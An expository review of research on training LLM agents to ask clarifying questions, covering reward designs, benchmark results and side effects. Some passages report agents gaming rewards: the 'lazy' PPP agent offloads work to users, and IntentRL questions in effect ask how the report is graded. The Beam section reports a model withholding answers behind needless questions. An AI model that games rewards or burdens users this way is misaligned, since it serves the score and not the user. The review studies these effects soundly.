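In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept the reward for finishing the task and added rewards for asking well and for respecting the user's preferences. They call the method PPP, for productive, proactive and personalized.

GPT-5 nano plays a simulated user who has the complete request, while the agent usually gets a vague version. Each time the user answers a question, it rates how much effort the answer took. A question is low-effort if the complete request contains the answer, medium-effort if the user can't or won't answer, and high-effort if the user would have to find out something new, for example by reading the code. The agent gains 0.05 if all of its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. Finishing the task perfectly earns 1, so a high-effort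 question is worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by at least 0.5.

The agent also gains 0.05 for following the user's stated preference and loses points for violating it. The researchers wrote 20 preferences and trained the agent on 12 of them. Some are realistic, such as wanting all the questions in one message or wanting the agent to ask only when it is truly stuck. Others mainly test obedience, such as wanting the questions in Italian or with a joke.

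They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, to find which functions in a program need changing and to answer hard research questions by searching a collection of documents. They also trained versions without the new parts of the reward, to see what each part contributed. The table shows the results for finding functions when requests were vague. The effort column gives the share of sessions with low user effort, and a session doesn't count if the agent asked nothing and got the task wrong.

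| Reward used in training | Task score | Low effort for the user | Followed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Finishing only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Finishing and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Finishing and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on all three rewards improved every measure, but the agent did no better at the task than one trained on finishing alone, except on the research questions, where it scored slightly higher (26.6 against 25.5, or about one more question in a test of 100). Scoring the questions therefore mostly helped the user, who had less work to do for about the same result. A developer who looked only at task scores would see little reason to include the extra rewards.

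Sun and colleagues write that optimizing only for the task harms interaction. The preference scores support this, falling from 69.1 to 57.4. The effort scores hardly changed, falling by about 1 point on this task and rising by 2 on the research questions. But as training went on without the effort reward, the model asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer. The researchers describe it as becoming lazy and relying on the user for information.

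The 21.6-point average lead over GPT-5 reported in the abstract covers all three measures on both tasks, and most of it comes from the effort and preference scores. GPT-5's task score for finding functions was 55.8, almost the same as the trained model's.

One in thirteen requests in PPP's training data was complete. The share of sessions in which the model asked a question rose from 50% to 100% on vague requests to find functions, but stayed low on complete requests. The model learned not to ask questions about complete requests even though it saw few of them, as the incentive calculation predicted for a model that can tell the two kinds apart. It may have told them apart partly by style, because a language model had written all of the vague versions.

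After training, the model also asked more questions during full software repairs, which it hadn't trained on. With vague requests, its questions per task rose from about 0.1 to 1.8, and its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. With complete requests, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%. These results come from 100 tasks, so the fall may be noise, but it is a reason to test trained agents on requests that need no questions.

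### Judging questions by their wording or their topic

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,000 artificial conversations about hotel, train and restaurant bookings, with ambiguities planted in them. Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and graded each question Qwen2.5-7B asked on qualities such as relevance, clarity and how precisely it targeted the missing information. In new conversations, Qwen's success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

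The grades may not have been essential. The researchers also trained a copy on pairs of conversations, one in which the agent asked a question and succeeded, and one in which it failed without asking. This copy reached 45.7%, and its difference from the copy trained with grades was well within the margin of error.

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for needless questions. It even encourages them, because a response with both written reasoning and a question gets the full format score, while one with reasoning alone can get only part of it. The shorter conversations suggest that the model didn't ask too much in this test, but the test was full of ambiguities. The same reward could lead the model to ask needless questions when users state their requests clearly.

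*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, to question the user before an agent begins a long research report, which it may spend half an hour on. Each request comes with a list of hidden intentions, and a question scores higher the closer its meaning is to one of them. The model also scores higher for asking one thing at a time. A second round of training added penalties for repeated and off-topic questions. An ideal question scores 3, and the first repeat scores −3.

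About 36% of the trained model's questions matched a hidden intention, and together they uncovered 27% of the intentions. Of the questions that OpenAI's research product asks on its own, 11% matched an intention, and together they uncovered 7%. (The paper swaps the definitions of precision and recall, but its discussion uses the terms in the usual sense.) Increasing the number of questions from three to nine uncovered more intentions and improved the reports, but increasing it from nine to twelve made the reports slightly worse.

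The improvement in the reports is partly circular. Luo and colleagues derived many of the hidden intentions from the criteria for grading the reports, so a model that asks about those intentions is in effect asking how its report will be graded. With Google's research agent, the overall grade rose from 39.4 to 45.3. The gains were smaller on a separate test that used real users' profiles and unaltered requests, where the score for fitting the user rose from 6.5 to 7.1. The model also has to ask nine questions even when a request is complete, so it learns which questions to ask without learning to judge whether any are needed.

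### A list of gaps known in advance

All of these methods train on requests whose missing parts somebody already knows. HiL-Bench has the blockers, CLARITI and PPP have the complete requests, IntentRL has the hidden intentions, and the information-gain reward needs the user's goal in writing. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng likewise convert ordinary question-and-answer pairs into conversations with explicit checkpoints. Real requests come without a list of what is missing, and if the manager could attach one to the request for a quarterly report, the agent would not need to ask.

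The list also limits which questions can earn a reward. Suppose a developer removes the quarter and the currency from a complete request for a sales report, and the agent asks whether to subtract returned goods. The original request never mentioned returns, although the total depends on them. A real manager would welcome the question. HiL-Bench's tool would mark it irrelevant and deduct 0.1, and CLARITI's judge would count it as unanswerable. In PPP the agent would lose 0.1 if the simulated user had no answer, and 0.5 if the user had to find one. Training would push the agent to ask only about the kinds of details that developers write down.

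SpeakRL's judge doesn't check questions against a list, so it could reward the question about returns, but it might also reward a clear, specific and relevant-sounding question whose answer would change nothing. Using a list could prevent that but would miss good questions that aren't on it, so a developer has to choose which error to accept.

One way to combine the two would be to have a model write several plausible answers to an unlisted question and check whether they would lead to different reports. For example, asking whether to subtract returns deserves some credit if subtracting them changes the total, even though nobody planned for the question. The check would have to account for how likely each answer is, because almost any question has some conceivable answer that would change the report.

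Session logs could supply more realistic examples of gaps in requests. When a developer tells a coding agent that they wanted numbered pages instead of endless scrolling, the correction shows what the agent should have asked. A company could collect these corrections and train a model to ask about the missing detail when given the original request. This method would still miss the wrong guesses that users never noticed, which are the ones where asking would have been most valuable.

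## Training on whole conversations and its side effects

A developer who rewards single questions has to define a good question in advance. The alternative is to run a simulated conversation to its end and score the result, so that a question earns credit only if the later work turns out better. Deciding how much of the result to credit to the question is hard, because an agent that asks the manager which quarter to use and then delivers the right report might have picked the right quarter anyway.

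### Early methods

STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) had a model practise asking simulated users questions. For each user, a model that knew the user's preferences wrote an ideal response. The method then trained the questioner on the conversations that made this response most likely.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) simulated several users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question. They trained the model to prefer the clarifying question whose answers best helped it recover what each user had meant. In the quarterly report example, asking which months to cover would distinguish between the two possible managers, but asking how long the report should be would not.

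Contrastive self-training (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on pairs of responses that take different actions, such as asking and answering. It simulates how the conversation would continue and makes new pairs as the model changes.

### Asking and carrying on from the same point

A good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped. To test whether it did, *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops a simulated conversation at some point, keeps the user's hidden goal the same, and has the agent continue from there several times. In some continuations, the agent first gets the answer to a particular question. In the others, it continues as it normally would and can still ask its own questions.

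value of question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

Suppose the manager wants the fiscal quarter, the right report scores 100, the wrong one scores 20, and each question subtracts 10. CLEAT normally runs five continuations from each point, which might go as follows.

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Carries on and picks the fiscal quarter | 100 |
| Carries on and picks the calendar quarter | 20 |
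| Asks about the quarter | 90 |
| Asks about the quarter | 90 |
| Asks about chart colours, then picks the calendar quarter | 10 |

Carrying on averages 60, so relative to that, the question about the quarter scores +30 and the question about colours scores −50. The −50 is mostly bad luck. Asking about colours doesn't change the odds of picking the right quarter, so the question's true value is −10. If the agent had guessed right in that one continuation, the question would have scored +30, the same as the useful question about the quarter. Training therefore has to average over many such comparisons.

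The comparisons train the agent and also a small predictor, which estimates a question's value from the conversation so far. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before changing the agent, run comparisons from 64 points and train the predictor on them.
2. At each of 16 new points, have a fixed model list up to six things to ask about. Choose one partly by its predicted value and another without using the predictions, then run the five continuations.
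3. Update the predictor with the measured values, and update the agent to favour continuations that beat the average for carrying on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated agent, for up to 120 rounds.
5. Refit the predictor on new comparisons made with the finished agent.

When the predictor is in use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, as long as that value is above zero. Once no question has a predicted value above zero, the agent continues by itself.

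The value-of-information rule assumes that whoever gets the answer makes the best use of it. CLEAT measures what the answer is worth to this particular agent, so an answer the agent ignores is worth nothing. This value changes during training. In one example, the user asked for a script to average data from a file. The untrained agent's script always used the first column, while the trained agent's script let the user choose a column by name. Asking which column the user meant was therefore less useful after training.

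Because the predictor helps choose the questions, some of them appear in training far more often than the agent would ask them. Huang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each option's contribution by the agent's probability of choosing it, divided by the probability that the comparison includes it. If the agent would choose a question 5% of the time and half of the comparisons include it, its weight is 0.1. On average, training then encourages asking as much as it would if the agent chose its own questions.

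That push is weak when the agent rarely asks, and the correction keeps it weak. But every comparison includes at least one question, so training can still compare asking with continuing without asking, even when the agent would almost never ask on its own.

### Where CLEAT's gains come from

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared CLEAT with 13 alternatives in ten test settings. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten. The table shows the scores for five of these settings, in percent. The third column gives the scores for ordinary reinforcement learning on the final result.

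| Test | Untrained | Result only | Best alternative | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning travel | 26.7 | 42.3 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Judging whether an instruction is vague | 65.7 | 66.1 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Answering questions with missing information | 38.7 | 39.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| Airline customer service | 23.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 24.9 |

The lead is large for travel and for vague instructions. In the seven other settings scored in percent, it is 0.8 to 2.8 points, about as much as scores varied between training runs.

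The gain in the travel setting came mostly from the paired comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 42.3%, and giving it the same list of candidate questions raised this only to 44.8%. Adding the comparisons and the predictor raised it to 56.2%, and letting the predictor help choose which questions to try raised it to 63.7%. When the researchers switched the predictor off after training, the agent still scored 59.5%, so it had learned a good deal itself. But when they repeated this test in five other settings, the agent without its predictor scored below the best alternative in four of them.

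Choosing questions by information gain, meaning how much an answer reveals about the user's goal, worked less well. On airline tasks, the agent scored 23.3% with this method, compared with 26.7% when no predictions guided the choice. Informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

CLEAT also beat contrastive self-training, but the comparison put the older method at a disadvantage. The researchers used a fixed set of pairs, whereas the original method makes new pairs during training.

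The trained agent still asks some unnecessary questions. It asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions, but it was right about whether to ask on only 84.0% of all instructions, vague or complete. It must therefore have asked needlessly on at least 16% of the complete ones. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for questions only if the benchmark sets one. Without a penalty, the predictor recommends asking whenever the expected benefit is above zero. A developer could correct this by adding a penalty for taking up the user's time.

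In addition to credit for the finished work, the reward for vague instructions included credit for meeting requirements that the user had left out, so someone still had to list them in advance.

This training would be harder to do on long tasks. The training conversations had to fit within 8,192 tokens, and a simulator can return to the same point as often as needed. An agent a hundred actions into a financial report would need five copies of its files and tools, and each copy might have to run for another hundred actions. A real manager couldn't replace the simulator, because a person can't answer the same question five times as if for the first time.

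### Rewarding what a conversation recovers

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses a simpler reward. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a model turn the rest into a request for an image. The assistant questions a simulated user and then writes a full description. The reward is the share of hidden details that this description contains. Training compares 32 conversations about the same request and favours those that scored above average.

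The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B. One practised with a patient user, who answered one question for every hidden detail. The other practised with an impatient user, who could stop answering at any time. The table shows the share of hidden details that each copy recovered in tests with a patient user.

| Assistant | Without asking | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
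| Trained with a patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with an impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% |

The gains over the untrained assistant were 50.6 and 48.7 points. Training hardly improved the descriptions the assistants wrote without asking, so the gains came from the conversations rather than better guesses.

Training an assistant with impatient users gave no clear advantage, although the researchers had expected it to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. When tested with an impatient user, the copy trained that way recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the copy trained with a patient user.

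Training also changed the kind of question the assistant asked. In the study with 76 people, the untrained assistant asked more yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sun was directly above a boat. The assistant trained with a patient user more often asked what the background should include. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per image with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and they finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But their answers were about 17 words longer, and the whole exchange was 267 words instead of 195.

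The reward probably encouraged these broad questions, because training limited how many questions the assistant could ask but not how much work each one took to answer. Broad questions work well for someone who is looking at the picture they want, but a manager who is asked "What should the report include?" has to specify most of the report themselves.

### Deciding when to stop asking

In another test, the assistants could decide when to stop asking, with a limit of two questions per hidden detail. Both trained copies stopped before recovering everything they could have. With a patient test user, the patient-trained copy asked 1.9 fewer questions than when the number was fixed and recovered about 8 points less. The impatient-trained copy asked 4.8 fewer and recovered about 13 points less.

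One likely reason is that neither copy had practised deciding whether to stop or ask another question. During training, the assistant kept asking until it reached the set number of questions or the user stopped answering. The reward could improve the assistant's questions, but it was never used to compare stopping with asking once more.

Whether the assistants asked too few questions depends on how much users mind answering them. The test requests had 8.6 hidden details on average. When the impatient-trained copy had to ask one question for each detail, it gained about 7 points per question over asking nothing. The questions it skipped by stopping early would have added only about 3 points each. Stopping early was a mistake by the study's measure, which doesn't penalize questions, but it would suit a user who would rather lose 3 points than answer another question. The study with real people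 doesn't settle this, because the assistant there kept asking until the person stopped or it reached 15 questions.

### When more questions don't help

An agent can also fail in ways that asking won't fix. In *Not Every User Says It All*, the retail success rate of the agent trained with clear customers fell by 12.7 points, to 41.2%, when 40% of the customers' sentences were inaudible. This drop alone doesn't show that the agent failed to ask customers to repeat themselves.

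Inaudible identifiers, such as order numbers, explain little of the 12.7-point difference. The agent asked for them 76% of the time, and it eventually recovered 94% of them. In the 2.8% of conversations where an identifier was never recovered, the reward was 28.9 points lower, which averages to a loss of only 0.8 points over all conversations.

This estimate combines results from two agents. The figures on asking come from an agent that was training with partly inaudible customers, while the 12.7-point loss comes from the agent trained with clear customers, which may have asked less. The estimate also leaves out other lost information, such as a preference or a condition.

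A second experiment resembles CLEAT's comparisons. The researchers copied 150 booking conversations at points where the agent seemed to have missed something, then continued each one under different conditions. The table shows each condition's gain over leaving the reply inaudible.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Restore the full reply | 11.0 |
| Have the agent ask for a repeat once, at that point | 4.5 |
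| Have the agent ask whenever something is inaudible | 1.3 |
| Name the missing booking details for the agent | 1.5 |

A single question at the right moment helped more than asking every time. An audit later found labelling errors in 45 of the 150 conversations. In the other 105, one well-timed question recovered only 3.0 of a possible 11.8 points.

The researchers also tried rewarding the agent for asking. One version of the training added a bonus of 0.1 for any attempt to recover information, and another added it only when the attempt recovered something the agent had missed. Neither made such attempts more common or improved success on 100 new tasks. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message, which was always fully audible. The bonuses also seldom affected what the agent learned, because they gave a signal that differed from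 the task reward in only 6.6% of the groups of attempts in the first version and 1.9% in the second. Each version had a single exploratory run, so a larger bonus might still work, although it would also reward routine questions more.

A method called STAGPO did better by giving each turn its own credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning on whole conversations gives every turn the same credit, whether the agent asked for a missing date or repeated a failed search. With STAGPO, the agent writes a note before each action about what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different attempts when their notes describe the same situation.

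Suppose three attempts reach a point where the day of a booking is missing. The first asks for the day and succeeds four turns later, the second asks and succeeds eight turns later, and the third guesses and fails. A success counts for 5% less with each further turn it takes, so the three turns score 0.81, 0.66 and 0. Subtracting their average of 0.49 gives the two questions credit of 0.32 and 0.17, and the guess −0.49. STAGPO then rescales these numbers. Unlike CLEAT, it doesn't need to rerun a conversation from the same point, but it can compare turns only when several attempts reach the same situation.

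On booking tasks with 40% of sentences inaudible, STAGPO raised success from 72.0% to 76.8% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The notes alone didn't produce the gain, because a copy of the smaller model that had the same initial fine-tuning and wrote the same notes, but learned in the ordinary way, reached only 60.1%. On the retail tasks, the larger model beat the best alternative by only one point, and STAGPO used a more detailed reward, so the evidence for STAGPO comes mainly from the booking tasks.

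### Questions that spread to other conversations

These experiments mostly test agents on tasks like the ones they trained on. A released assistant also has many conversations where no important information is missing, and training can affect those too.

Reflection describes such a case in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Beam combines two separately trained models, one for agent work and one for conversation, safety and following instructions. The second model's training included tool-use tasks in which it helped a simulated user, for example in customer service. Some tasks required follow-up questions because the user withheld information at first. After this training, the model also asked needless questions in other conversations.

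Reflection responded by adding two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalises unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions, and the other penalises withholding content, such as by asking for clarification when the model should have answered. Reflection set the size of each penalty according to how well the grader's flags matched human labels, then multiplied the reward by the graders' scores. Needless questions became less common, but Reflection gives no figures for the original problem or the improvement.

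As in the incentive calculation, the cause may be that the model couldn't tell which requests were missing information. If Beam's training taught the model that users expect questions, instead of teaching it to notice missing information, the model would tend to ask questions wherever there is a user.

Spillover can also be helpful. Trinh and colleagues trained a model on database tasks, which improved its questions about software. To find out whether a model has learned when to ask, a developer also needs to test it on complete requests of a kind it didn't train on.

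Reflection's experience also makes it more plausible that a habit of not asking, learned on long tasks without a user, could spread to ordinary conversations, but it isn't a test of this.

Reflection has a way to forecast such changes before a long training run. It measures how common a behaviour is at the start, p, and how much the reward favours it over the alternatives. The behaviour's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), then change at a rate proportional to

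p × (1 − p) × reward advantage

This formula has the same form as the push on asking in the incentive calculation. Reflection found that it correctly predicted whether certain unwanted behaviours would increase or decrease under different rewards, and used the predictions to reduce needless formatting. A developer could apply the formula to questions by checking how often a model asks them in ordinary conversations and whether the reward favours responses that do.

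The correction could also make the model ask too few useful questions. Reflection's helpfulness training cuts each conversation off after the user's first message and compares the model's response with a reference answer. If the model asks a question, nobody replies, so the reward can't reflect how much an answer would have helped. The graders target only needless questions, but a grader that mistakes a useful question for a needless one pushes the model back towards guessing. Adding some incomplete requests and a simulated user who replies would allow the training to reward useful questions in ordinary conversation as well.
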